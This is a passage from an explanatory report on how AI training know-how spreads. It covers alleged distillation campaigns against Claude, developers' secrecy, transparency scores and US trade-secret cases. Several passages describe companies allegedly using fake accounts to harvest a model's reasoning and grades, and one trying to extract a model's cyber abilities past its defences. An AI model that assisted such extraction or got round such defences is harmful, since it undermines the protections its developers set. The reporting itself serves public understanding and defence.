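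The alleged campaigns collected more than finished answers. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a given answer, which would supply the kind of text that R1's students trained on. It also reportedly had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. With this method, the student trains on its own attempts and the teacher only grades them. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic later accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which would have given them real users' questions with Claude's answers.

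The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Epoch AI guesses that there are about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 130 billion tokens, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 billion, about a third as many as those examples. Some exchanges may have been ordinary work, such as programming, and never used for training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in an interview for Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

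The June and September figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. The alleged number of exchanges rose about fivefold, while the number of accounts fell from 25,000 to 3,500. The periods they cover differ by only a month at each end, so Anthropic may have later found much more activity or counted different groups of accounts.

### Replies and countermeasures

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper reported on the June claim in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.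 SenseTime was on Anthropic's September list, so Tian's former employer has a stake in the dispute, as Anthropic does.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had earlier stated that the base model behind R1 was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Their statement covers pre-training, whereas most of the alleged copying would have been useful in post-training.

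Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the same firms of using others' data without permission. Some American companies may also copy Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

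OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first statement. Leading Western developers then agreed to work together against distillation. Anthropic said it was building programs to detect suspicious patterns of requests, sharing information with competitors and cloud providers, and checking some types of account more strictly. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

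On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of these campaigns, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It recommends better detection, more information sharing, and subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. China's government rejected the allegations and threatened to retaliate if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI.

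The agencies' claim about the core of the strategy goes beyond their evidence. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later update, but not for the original model.

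It is too early to tell whether the countermeasures work. Anthropic reported far more exchanges in September than in February, either because the campaigns grew or because it became better at finding them. Blocking accounts also cannot stop a developer from buying records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model, which Tom's Hardware describes as another source of training data.

### What a copied model still lacks

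Klein argued that distillation lets a competitor extract the results of a company's reinforcement learning. Results from the models distilled from R1 support this for mathematics, since those models did well on AIME without any reinforcement learning of their own. But Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, doubts that distillation alone can produce good reasoning across many kinds of task. A model that operates a computer, for example, has to recover from its own mistakes, and a collection of its teacher's successes contains few of those mistakes. Its developer will probably still need practice tasks, reliable ways to grade them, and the software to run large-scale reinforcement learning.

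Copied answers also reveal little about how to do that training. To train R1-Zero, the version that relied purely on reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, ran 10,400 training steps, and gave rewards for correct answers and the right format. Outsiders know these details because DeepSeek published them, as none are visible in the 800,000 examples.

This know-how can be worth more than the computing time it saves. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU-hours, or $284,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per hour, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. A large competitor could easily afford that, so training on R1's answers would mainly save it the work of finding a successful training method.

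But a developer that copies the answers without learning the method has to keep copying. Anthropic claims that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a company depends on a rival's outputs, the rival can slow it down by withholding its best models or guarding them more closely. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, found Fable's defences too difficult, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

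Secrecy therefore protects a training method better than it protects the abilities the method produces. An AI company can keep its data, reward design and failed experiments secret for years, but to earn money from a model it has to show customers the model's answers, and a competitor could use any useful answer as a training example.

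## What developers keep secret and how it passes between them

Leading developers used to publish most of their training methods. Ben Cottier, who traced the spread of GPT-3, found that the papers on GPT-3 and similar models almost always gave the algorithmic details and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a team chooses before training. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google all did this while competing with each other. Developers shared much less of their code and data. Of the nine models Cottier studied, five had training code that their developers kept private, and only one team released its full dataset.

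OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained first to predict the next token and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

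Other companies followed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have practically stopped reporting their models' parameter counts. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. Developers have long kept code secret, as Cottier's cases show, but only recently have they begun to withhold the basic design of a leading model.

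### Google's six-month embargo

Google published the transformer in 2017, but it now puts much tighter limits on what its researchers can publish. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind required several approvals before publication and had introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). A current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

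Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If so, DeepMind uses the rules for more than protecting technical secrets.

All these accounts are based on one newspaper article. It drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had also delayed publication before. Cottier estimates that it held back the paper on its Gopher model for nine months.

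Six months is still a long time in this field. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost halves during a six-month embargo. By the time competitors could read the paper, they might have found the method themselves or moved on to a better one.

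### What the transparency scores measure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies every year on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023, the first year, to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

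Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

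The scores are a poor guide to how much a competitor could learn. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but IBM's models are not among the strongest. DeepSeek scored 32 even though its reports give the formulas for its attention layers and the settings for its reinforcement learning. Only 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources that went into a model, and 20 of those concern data, which DeepSeek keeps mostly secret. A competitor would probably learn more from DeepSeek's reports than from IBM's. It would learn still more from the fully open Olmo models, whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, is not in the index.

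Paper counts give a similar picture, with similar problems. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team looked for research by all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, according to the Chinese newspaper article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers.

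This study leaves out Google and Meta, which are not private companies, and it doesn't count blog posts or technical reports on company websites, where many start-ups now announce their work. It also doesn't measure what a paper contains. For example, GPT-4's report is many pages long, but a competitor could learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model.

### Why companies still publish

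A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, points out in the same article that AI companies usually gain little from disclosing an advance. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calls the transformer paper the classic cautionary tale, since Google patented parts of the technique but nobody pays Google to use it.

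Companies still publish research, partly to help them recruit. Cottier's best guess was that top researchers want credit for their work and prefer a laboratory that lets them publish it in enough detail for others to check. A developer that stops publishing may find it harder to hire them. That risk didn't stop OpenAI from withholding details in 2023, perhaps because access to the best models and the most chips had become enough to attract researchers.

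Some companies publish because they sell something else. Nvidia released the code for its Megatron language model, but not the trained model. The code makes it easier for others to train large models on Nvidia's chips. Another reason to publish may be that business customers want to know what they are buying. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about data, computing power and other inputs.

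A developer can also benefit when others improve its published method. Zhipu, for example, published a fix that helped DeepSeek's latent attention work with the Muon optimiser, and DeepSeek later used the same kind of fix. If DeepSeek had kept latent attention secret, it would have had to find and solve the problem alone.

Companies can also be selective about what they publish. Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for everyone's benefit, and that this work had no commercial value for about the first four years. Anthropic has been much less open about its training methods.

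### What the missing details are worth

Cottier tried to estimate how much particular kinds of information helped, or would have helped, the teams that followed OpenAI. One of these teams was EleutherAI, a research group of mostly part-time contributors, which built the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B. Another was at Meta, where professional engineers built the much larger OPT-175B.

| Information | Team | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
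|---|---|---|---|
| All hyperparameters | Any team copying a GPT-3-like model | 8% of total compute cost | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's published hyperparameters | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Code for training GPT-3 | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Code for training GPT-3 | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

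EleutherAI took its hyperparameters from GPT-3 because it could not afford to test alternatives on a model of that size. It did not have OpenAI's code, which Cottier thinks would have saved EleutherAI four times as much time as it would have saved Meta. Meta's engineers could write most of that code themselves. Published files are therefore most useful to people who lack the skill to replace them, and the leading companies, which have their own code, gain the least from old ones.

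These are one researcher's guesses about copying a model whose design was already public. A team trying to match a frontier model of 2026 lacks far more information, including the mixture of training data, which even the developers of open-weight models usually keep secret. Since newer public datasets gave a 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, a four-week delay probably understates what good data is worth now.

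OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss doesn't specify the tasks used for reinforcement learning. For this stage, a developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, simulated computers on which a model can practise, and graders that the model can't fool. Buck and Anders particularly want to learn more about this stage, including whether training a model's final answers also changes the reasoning it writes beforehand. If it does, that reasoning may be a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

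Failed experiments are even harder for an outsider to reconstruct. A competitor can see from a product that something worked, but not what the developer tried first. Cottier estimates that the final training run used only about a quarter of the total compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 project, and a little more than a quarter for Meta's OPT-175B. Experiments and failed attempts account for much of the rest, and a company that already knew their results could have skipped some of them.

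Failures can also concern a whole research direction. Buck and Anders think that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not produce enormous gains by itself. A competitor without that knowledge could have spent its budget on this approach expecting those gains.

Some developers do publish their failures. In the first version of their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers described two approaches that had not worked well for them. One rewarded the model for each step of its reasoning, and the other searched through many possible continuations, much as a chess program searches through moves. Few competitors disclose as much about their failures, and DeepSeek described these attempts only briefly.

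### Practical skill in a training run

The last kind of missing knowledge is how to run thousands of chips together. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that every company has somewhat different hardware and has to design its training around it. The researcher said that training a leading model also requires experts who can debug the process and enough compute to train the model several times, "since the first try will probably not work".

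Hugging Face's guide to training SmolLM3 shows what such debugging involves. During the main run, the error in predicting the next token fell normally, but the model's test scores were lower than expected. The team noticed because it had trained a smaller model a year earlier and could compare the two at the same stage. It ruled out the differences between the two runs one by one until it reached the code that splits the model's matrices across several GPUs. This code gave every GPU the same random seed, so pieces of a matrix started with related random numbers instead of independent ones.

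The fix was simply to give each GPU its own seed. Finding the problem took people who thought the test scores looked wrong even though the usual graph looked fine, and who had good records of an earlier run. A newcomer with the same code might have finished training and released a slightly worse model without knowing why.

### Employees and gossip

Employees take this kind of skill with them when they change jobs. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the end of 2020, he and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic. They had a first version of their chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but delayed its release by about six months because they were unsure of its safety. In less than two years, and with a great deal of money for chips, this experienced group had built a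 laboratory that could compete with OpenAI.

The transformer's inventors also dispersed. Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI and Llion Jones to Sakana AI. Individual careers are easy to follow, but they don't show how often researchers move between the leading companies or how much know-how they take with them.

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). This could slow the flow of skill into American companies, or leave more of it in other countries. These figures do not cover moves between American companies, such as when a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic.

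Academics have also been moving to AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and cites access to inside information as one attraction. Pay is another, since an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in these fields. Academics who move gain access to the companies' secrets, but the secrets stay inside the companies, and fewer independent experts are left to question them.

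Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him, unprompted, what seem to be important secrets. Some companies are good at keeping track of rumours about their competitors. A rumour rarely contains enough detail to rebuild a method, but a team can use it to decide which ideas to try first.

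Companies limit such leaks by dividing information among their staff, so that each employee knows only part of the recipe. Buck nevertheless estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of a well-connected outsider to that of the chief executive. Contracts also restrict what employees may say, and some Google DeepMind researchers want to be released from theirs to talk about the dangers of AI, as The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports.

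Outside safety testers are a newer worry for the companies. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what these testers may publish (as described in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A tester who sees how a company trains its models could reveal something useful to a competitor. But a company could also cite trade secrets to suppress an embarrassing result, and the public would have no way to tell which reason was the real one.

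### Guessing and independent discovery

A released product gives competitors further clues. Competitors can train on its answers or learn from it that something is possible, as they did when o1 appeared. Buck and Anders expect these clues to become scarcer as companies sell finished applications, such as coding agents, instead of direct access to a model. Users often can't tell how many models an application uses or what instructions those models receive.

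Competitors can also make the same discovery independently. Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it in 2022, but don't say how they learned it. It could have reached them through a conversation or a new employee. But all three companies were running similar experiments on similar models, and how best to divide compute between parameters and data was an obvious thing to measure.

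The rule is one of the most valuable improvements known. Three companies had it, and keeping it secret gave them an advantage over everyone else but not over each other. That advantage lasted only until one of them published the rule.

GPT-3 is a counterexample. Google had the resources to train such a model earlier but didn't, and no other developer announced a similar one until a year after OpenAI's paper. A researcher at DeepMind told Cottier that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push" to the company's own work on larger models. Independent discovery seems to take longer when teams still need a reason to look for something than when several are already looking for it.

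### A crystal ball and a few lines of code

Buck's estimate that inside information is worth 2.5 months of foresight comes from a thought experiment. He imagined choosing between working at a frontier company, with all the private information an employee normally gets, and staying outside with a crystal ball that shows what he will know in n months. He asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well.

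He says the figure is so low because companies now release their models soon after finishing them, open-weight models reveal many of the methods, and employees learn little about other companies' secrets. He ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind the training that shapes a model's character and behaviour.

The figure applies to an unusually well-informed outsider, because Buck already talks to company researchers regularly. Someone without those contacts would be missing more. The figure also measures usefulness for safety, and a detail that doubles the speed of training could be almost useless for that purpose but worth a fortune to a competitor.

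The best-known claim on the other side comes from Amodei. In his March 2025 talk, he warned of industrial espionage and said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the American government to help protect companies like his at the time, so he had a reason to stress the value of the secrets, but he also knows them far better than any outsider does.

A rough calculation shows that the two claims could both be true, even though they sound contradictory. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at $100 million, but suppose he meant the saving on a training run that costs $1 billion. A secret that saves a tenth of the cost has a compute-equivalent gain of only 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. At Amodei's rate of fourfold progress a year, the field makes that much progress in about four weeks.

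| Compute-equivalent gain | Saving on a $1 billion run | Time for the field to progress as much, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (RMSNorm, in small models) | $83 million | 3 weeks |
| 1.11 | $100 million | 4 weeks |
| 1.17 (SwiGLU, in small models) | $145 million | 6 weeks |
| 1.33 | $250 million | 2.5 months |
| 10 | $900 million | 20 months |
| 100 | $990 million | 40 months |

RMSNorm and SwiGLU are public, and each takes a few lines of code. If their gains held up in large models, each would be worth roughly $100 million to a developer with a billion-dollar training run. So a secret can be worth a lot of money and still give its owner only a few weeks' lead. Its dollar value also grows with the size of the run, even if the technique gets no better.

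The main disagreement is about whether such secrets accumulate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that they do. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and thought their algorithmic secrets could easily be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute if the laboratories protected them. Based on the table, that would be a lead of about two to three years, roughly ten times Buck's 2.5 months.

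Later events mostly count against the larger figure. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning method behind o1 brought about a tenfold gain. That should have been worth a 20-month lead, but DeepSeek released a comparable model after four months. Amodei himself said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Good security at one laboratory does not stop other companies from inventing their own versions of its secrets.

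But Aschenbrenner's claim depended on the secrets being well guarded, and he thought security at the laboratories was very poor. He could reply that the secrets would have lasted longer with better security. Small advantages can also add up. A company with ten improvements of 1.2-fold each that its competitors don't know about would be up to six times as efficient as them, although such gains usually overlap. Buck's argument that open models stay close behind does not rule this out, because those models may have caught up partly by training on the closed models' answers.

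So far, a single secret seems to give a developer a lead of weeks or months, and a lead of years would require many secrets at once. Buck expects the gap to grow if companies' own AI systems speed up their research, partly because there might be less gossip.

### Google's "no moat" memo

A few people have gone further than Buck and denied that the leading companies had any lasting advantage. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet two months earlier, and hobbyists were fine-tuning it very cheaply by training small additional matrices and leaving the original ones unchanged. The researcher thought these hobbyists would soon outdo Google and OpenAI, and recommended that Google work with them.

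The prediction was wrong about the next year. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when the memo leaked, and no open model matched it until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B fourteen months later, in July 2024. Meta had trained that model from scratch at great expense. Fine-tuning had made small models pleasant to talk to without giving them the knowledge and reasoning of a larger one, so early demonstrations made the gap look smaller than it was.

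The memo was more accurate about secrecy. By 2026, the best open-weight models were usually three to seven months behind the best closed ones, which would be hard to explain if the closed developers' methods were both decisive and well hidden. But the companies that narrowed the gap, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had their own researchers and thousands of chips. Google did the opposite of what the memo recommended. Two years after the memo, it was making its researchers wait six months to publish.

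## Trade-secret law and the security of methods

A company can protect a valuable training method by suing people who take it and by making it harder to take. US law gives the company a strong claim against an employee who copies its files, but almost none against a competitor who works out the same method on its own.

### What counts as a trade secret

Theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime in the United States since 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets owners sue in federal court. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a trade secret must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The firm thinks a frontier model's weights and private training methods easily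 meet this test.

Trade secrets can include code, formulas, settings and even records of failed experiments. The owner's measures to keep them secret only have to be reasonable, such as passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on who can open a file. But publication permanently ends the protection, so after June 2017 Google could no longer claim the contents of "Attention Is All You Need" as a trade secret.

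The owner must also prove misappropriation, which means someone knowingly acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes from this definition independent discovery and reverse engineering, both of which matter a great deal in AI.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it. If each company found the rule through its own experiments, all three could have held the same trade secret at once, and none could have stopped the others from using it.

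Reverse engineering means studying a lawfully obtained product to work out how it was made. A competitor can download an open-weight model and read its architecture from the files. Academics were likewise free to build RoseTTAFold from public hints about AlphaFold 2. A contract that forbids such study binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Patents and the transformer

A patent would cover both exceptions, because it applies even to someone who invents the same thing independently. In return, the owner has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

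| | Trade secret | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, and publication ends the protection | Full description, usually public 18 months after filing |
| Duration | As long as the information stays secret | 20 years from filing |
| Competitor discovers the same method independently | May use it | Needs permission |
| Competitor works it out from a product | May use it | Needs permission |

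Patents are poorly suited to most training methods. The owner would have to disclose how the method works, and could rarely find out whether competitors were using it, because training happens in private. US courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas that merely run on an ordinary computer. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made many software patents vulnerable for this reason.

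Google first applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before the paper came out, and the US patent office granted it in October 2019. The patent's main claim describes a network with an encoder and a decoder. Most later language models have only a decoder, but Google obtained a separate patent on that design.

These patents have not stopped OpenAI, DeepSeek or anyone else from building transformers, and Google does not appear to have sued any of them over the design. If it had, competitors could have responded by challenging the patents as abstract ideas or by suing Google over patents of their own. The patents may still help Google defend itself, since it could use them to countersue a company that sued it.

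### What employees may take with them

Engineers who change jobs may use their general skill and experience, even if they gained it at a previous employer's expense. Someone who has learned to debug training runs on thousands of GPUs can do the same work for a competitor, but may not hand over the first employer's secret data mixture. In most states, this applies even if the engineer memorised the numbers rather than copying a file.

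The boundary between a trade secret and ordinary expertise is hardest to draw for tacit knowledge. An owner who sues has to identify the secret specifically enough for a court to separate it from that expertise, which is easier with a document than with a sense of which experiments look promising. Failed experiments also pose a problem, because a researcher cannot forget that an approach failed, and a new employer may never notice that the researcher is avoiding it.

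California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete agreements, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, federal judges cannot ban someone from taking a new job. They can restrict the person's work there only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

British law defines trade secrets in nearly the same way and also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. But British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. China's definition is similar. Chinese labour law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, provided the employer pays them during that time. Chinese law can shift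 the burden of proof to the accused company once the secret's owner has produced preliminary evidence.

Non-competes could noticeably slow the spread of know-how. Most single secrets seem to give a lead of weeks or months, so an engineer who has to wait a year before joining a competitor may arrive with little that is still new. California generally does not enforce non-competes, so an engineer there could start the next day.

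### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He founded one of them, Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

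The secrets concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run its models. They included the designs of its GPU systems and its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department's description mentions no training data or learning algorithms. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", reads a Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

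At trial, the defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see most of the documents, and that nobody had shown the documents were used commercially. The jury rejected this, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Juries do not give reasons, but the verdict suggests that a company can share information widely among its staff and still take reasonable measures to protect it.

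In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. Those charges required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence that he did so during the period of the uploads. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote of helping China to catch up in computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended.

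The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years per count, but the sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months, which the judge considered too little. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

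Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department is seeking to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related Chinese entities, and a start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan. The department's accusation closely follows the wording of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used that law in February, against a Russian-linked network that bought stolen hacking tools, according to the National Law Review's *What Every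 Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

Sanctions can reach companies that American courts cannot, but they come long after the theft. Ding made his first uploads more than four years before the State Department acted. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

### xAI's lawsuits

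The main civil dispute began in August 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused him of breach of contract, fraud, unauthorised access to data, and misappropriation of trade secrets about its chatbot, Grok. According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of company shares, quit three days later to join OpenAI, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

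In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to get confidential information, including source code. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI claimed that two employees had stolen code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but it did not claim that the recruiter had told them to. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* argued that the complaint did not allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or known about the secrets.

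Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had merely identified eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed it in June, this time without permission to refile.

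In her second decision, she held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she also found xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. This leaves companies a lot of room to learn from the people they hire. The decision concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it did not settle whether Li took anything from xAI.

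xAI has appealed. In its opening brief of August 2026, it argued that Lin had misapplied the Defend Trade Secrets Act and given too little weight to supporting claims from former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). If xAI wins, companies may have to be more careful about what they ask job applicants.

Apple has since sued OpenAI as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* notes that the case raises almost the same question, which is whether a company acquires a competitor's secrets by hiring aggressively from it. The dispute followed OpenAI's move into hardware, so it probably concerns devices more than model training.

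### Proving that a model contains a secret

Lin dismissed xAI's case early, so the court never had to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model is a long list of numbers, and they don't obviously show whether it was trained with a better learning-rate schedule. The model may score higher, but better data or more compute could have the same effect.

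A trade-secret owner whose lawsuit reaches discovery can demand the competitor's code, training logs and internal messages. These could show that an engineer pasted in a stolen file, but they would show much less if the engineer had only suggested an idea in a meeting and colleagues had then tested and rewritten it. The owner doesn't always have to prove that the competitor used the secret, because knowingly acquiring it by improper means is already unlawful. Without that proof, though, the owner will struggle to show how much money the theft cost.

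The known cases are a poor sample of how know-how leaks. Ding copied files and left a record on Google's network, and xAI's most concrete claims concern source code. Neither case shows whether a company can protect a training method that a former employee remembers. That kind of leak may be far more common, but it rarely produces enough evidence for a lawsuit.

### Training on a model's answers

Distillation is harder to classify because the competitor never sees the secret files. Beck Reed Riden separates the training method, which can clearly be a trade secret, from the answers a model gives customers. It is much less clear whether those answers can be secret, or whether collecting them in bulk can count as misappropriation.

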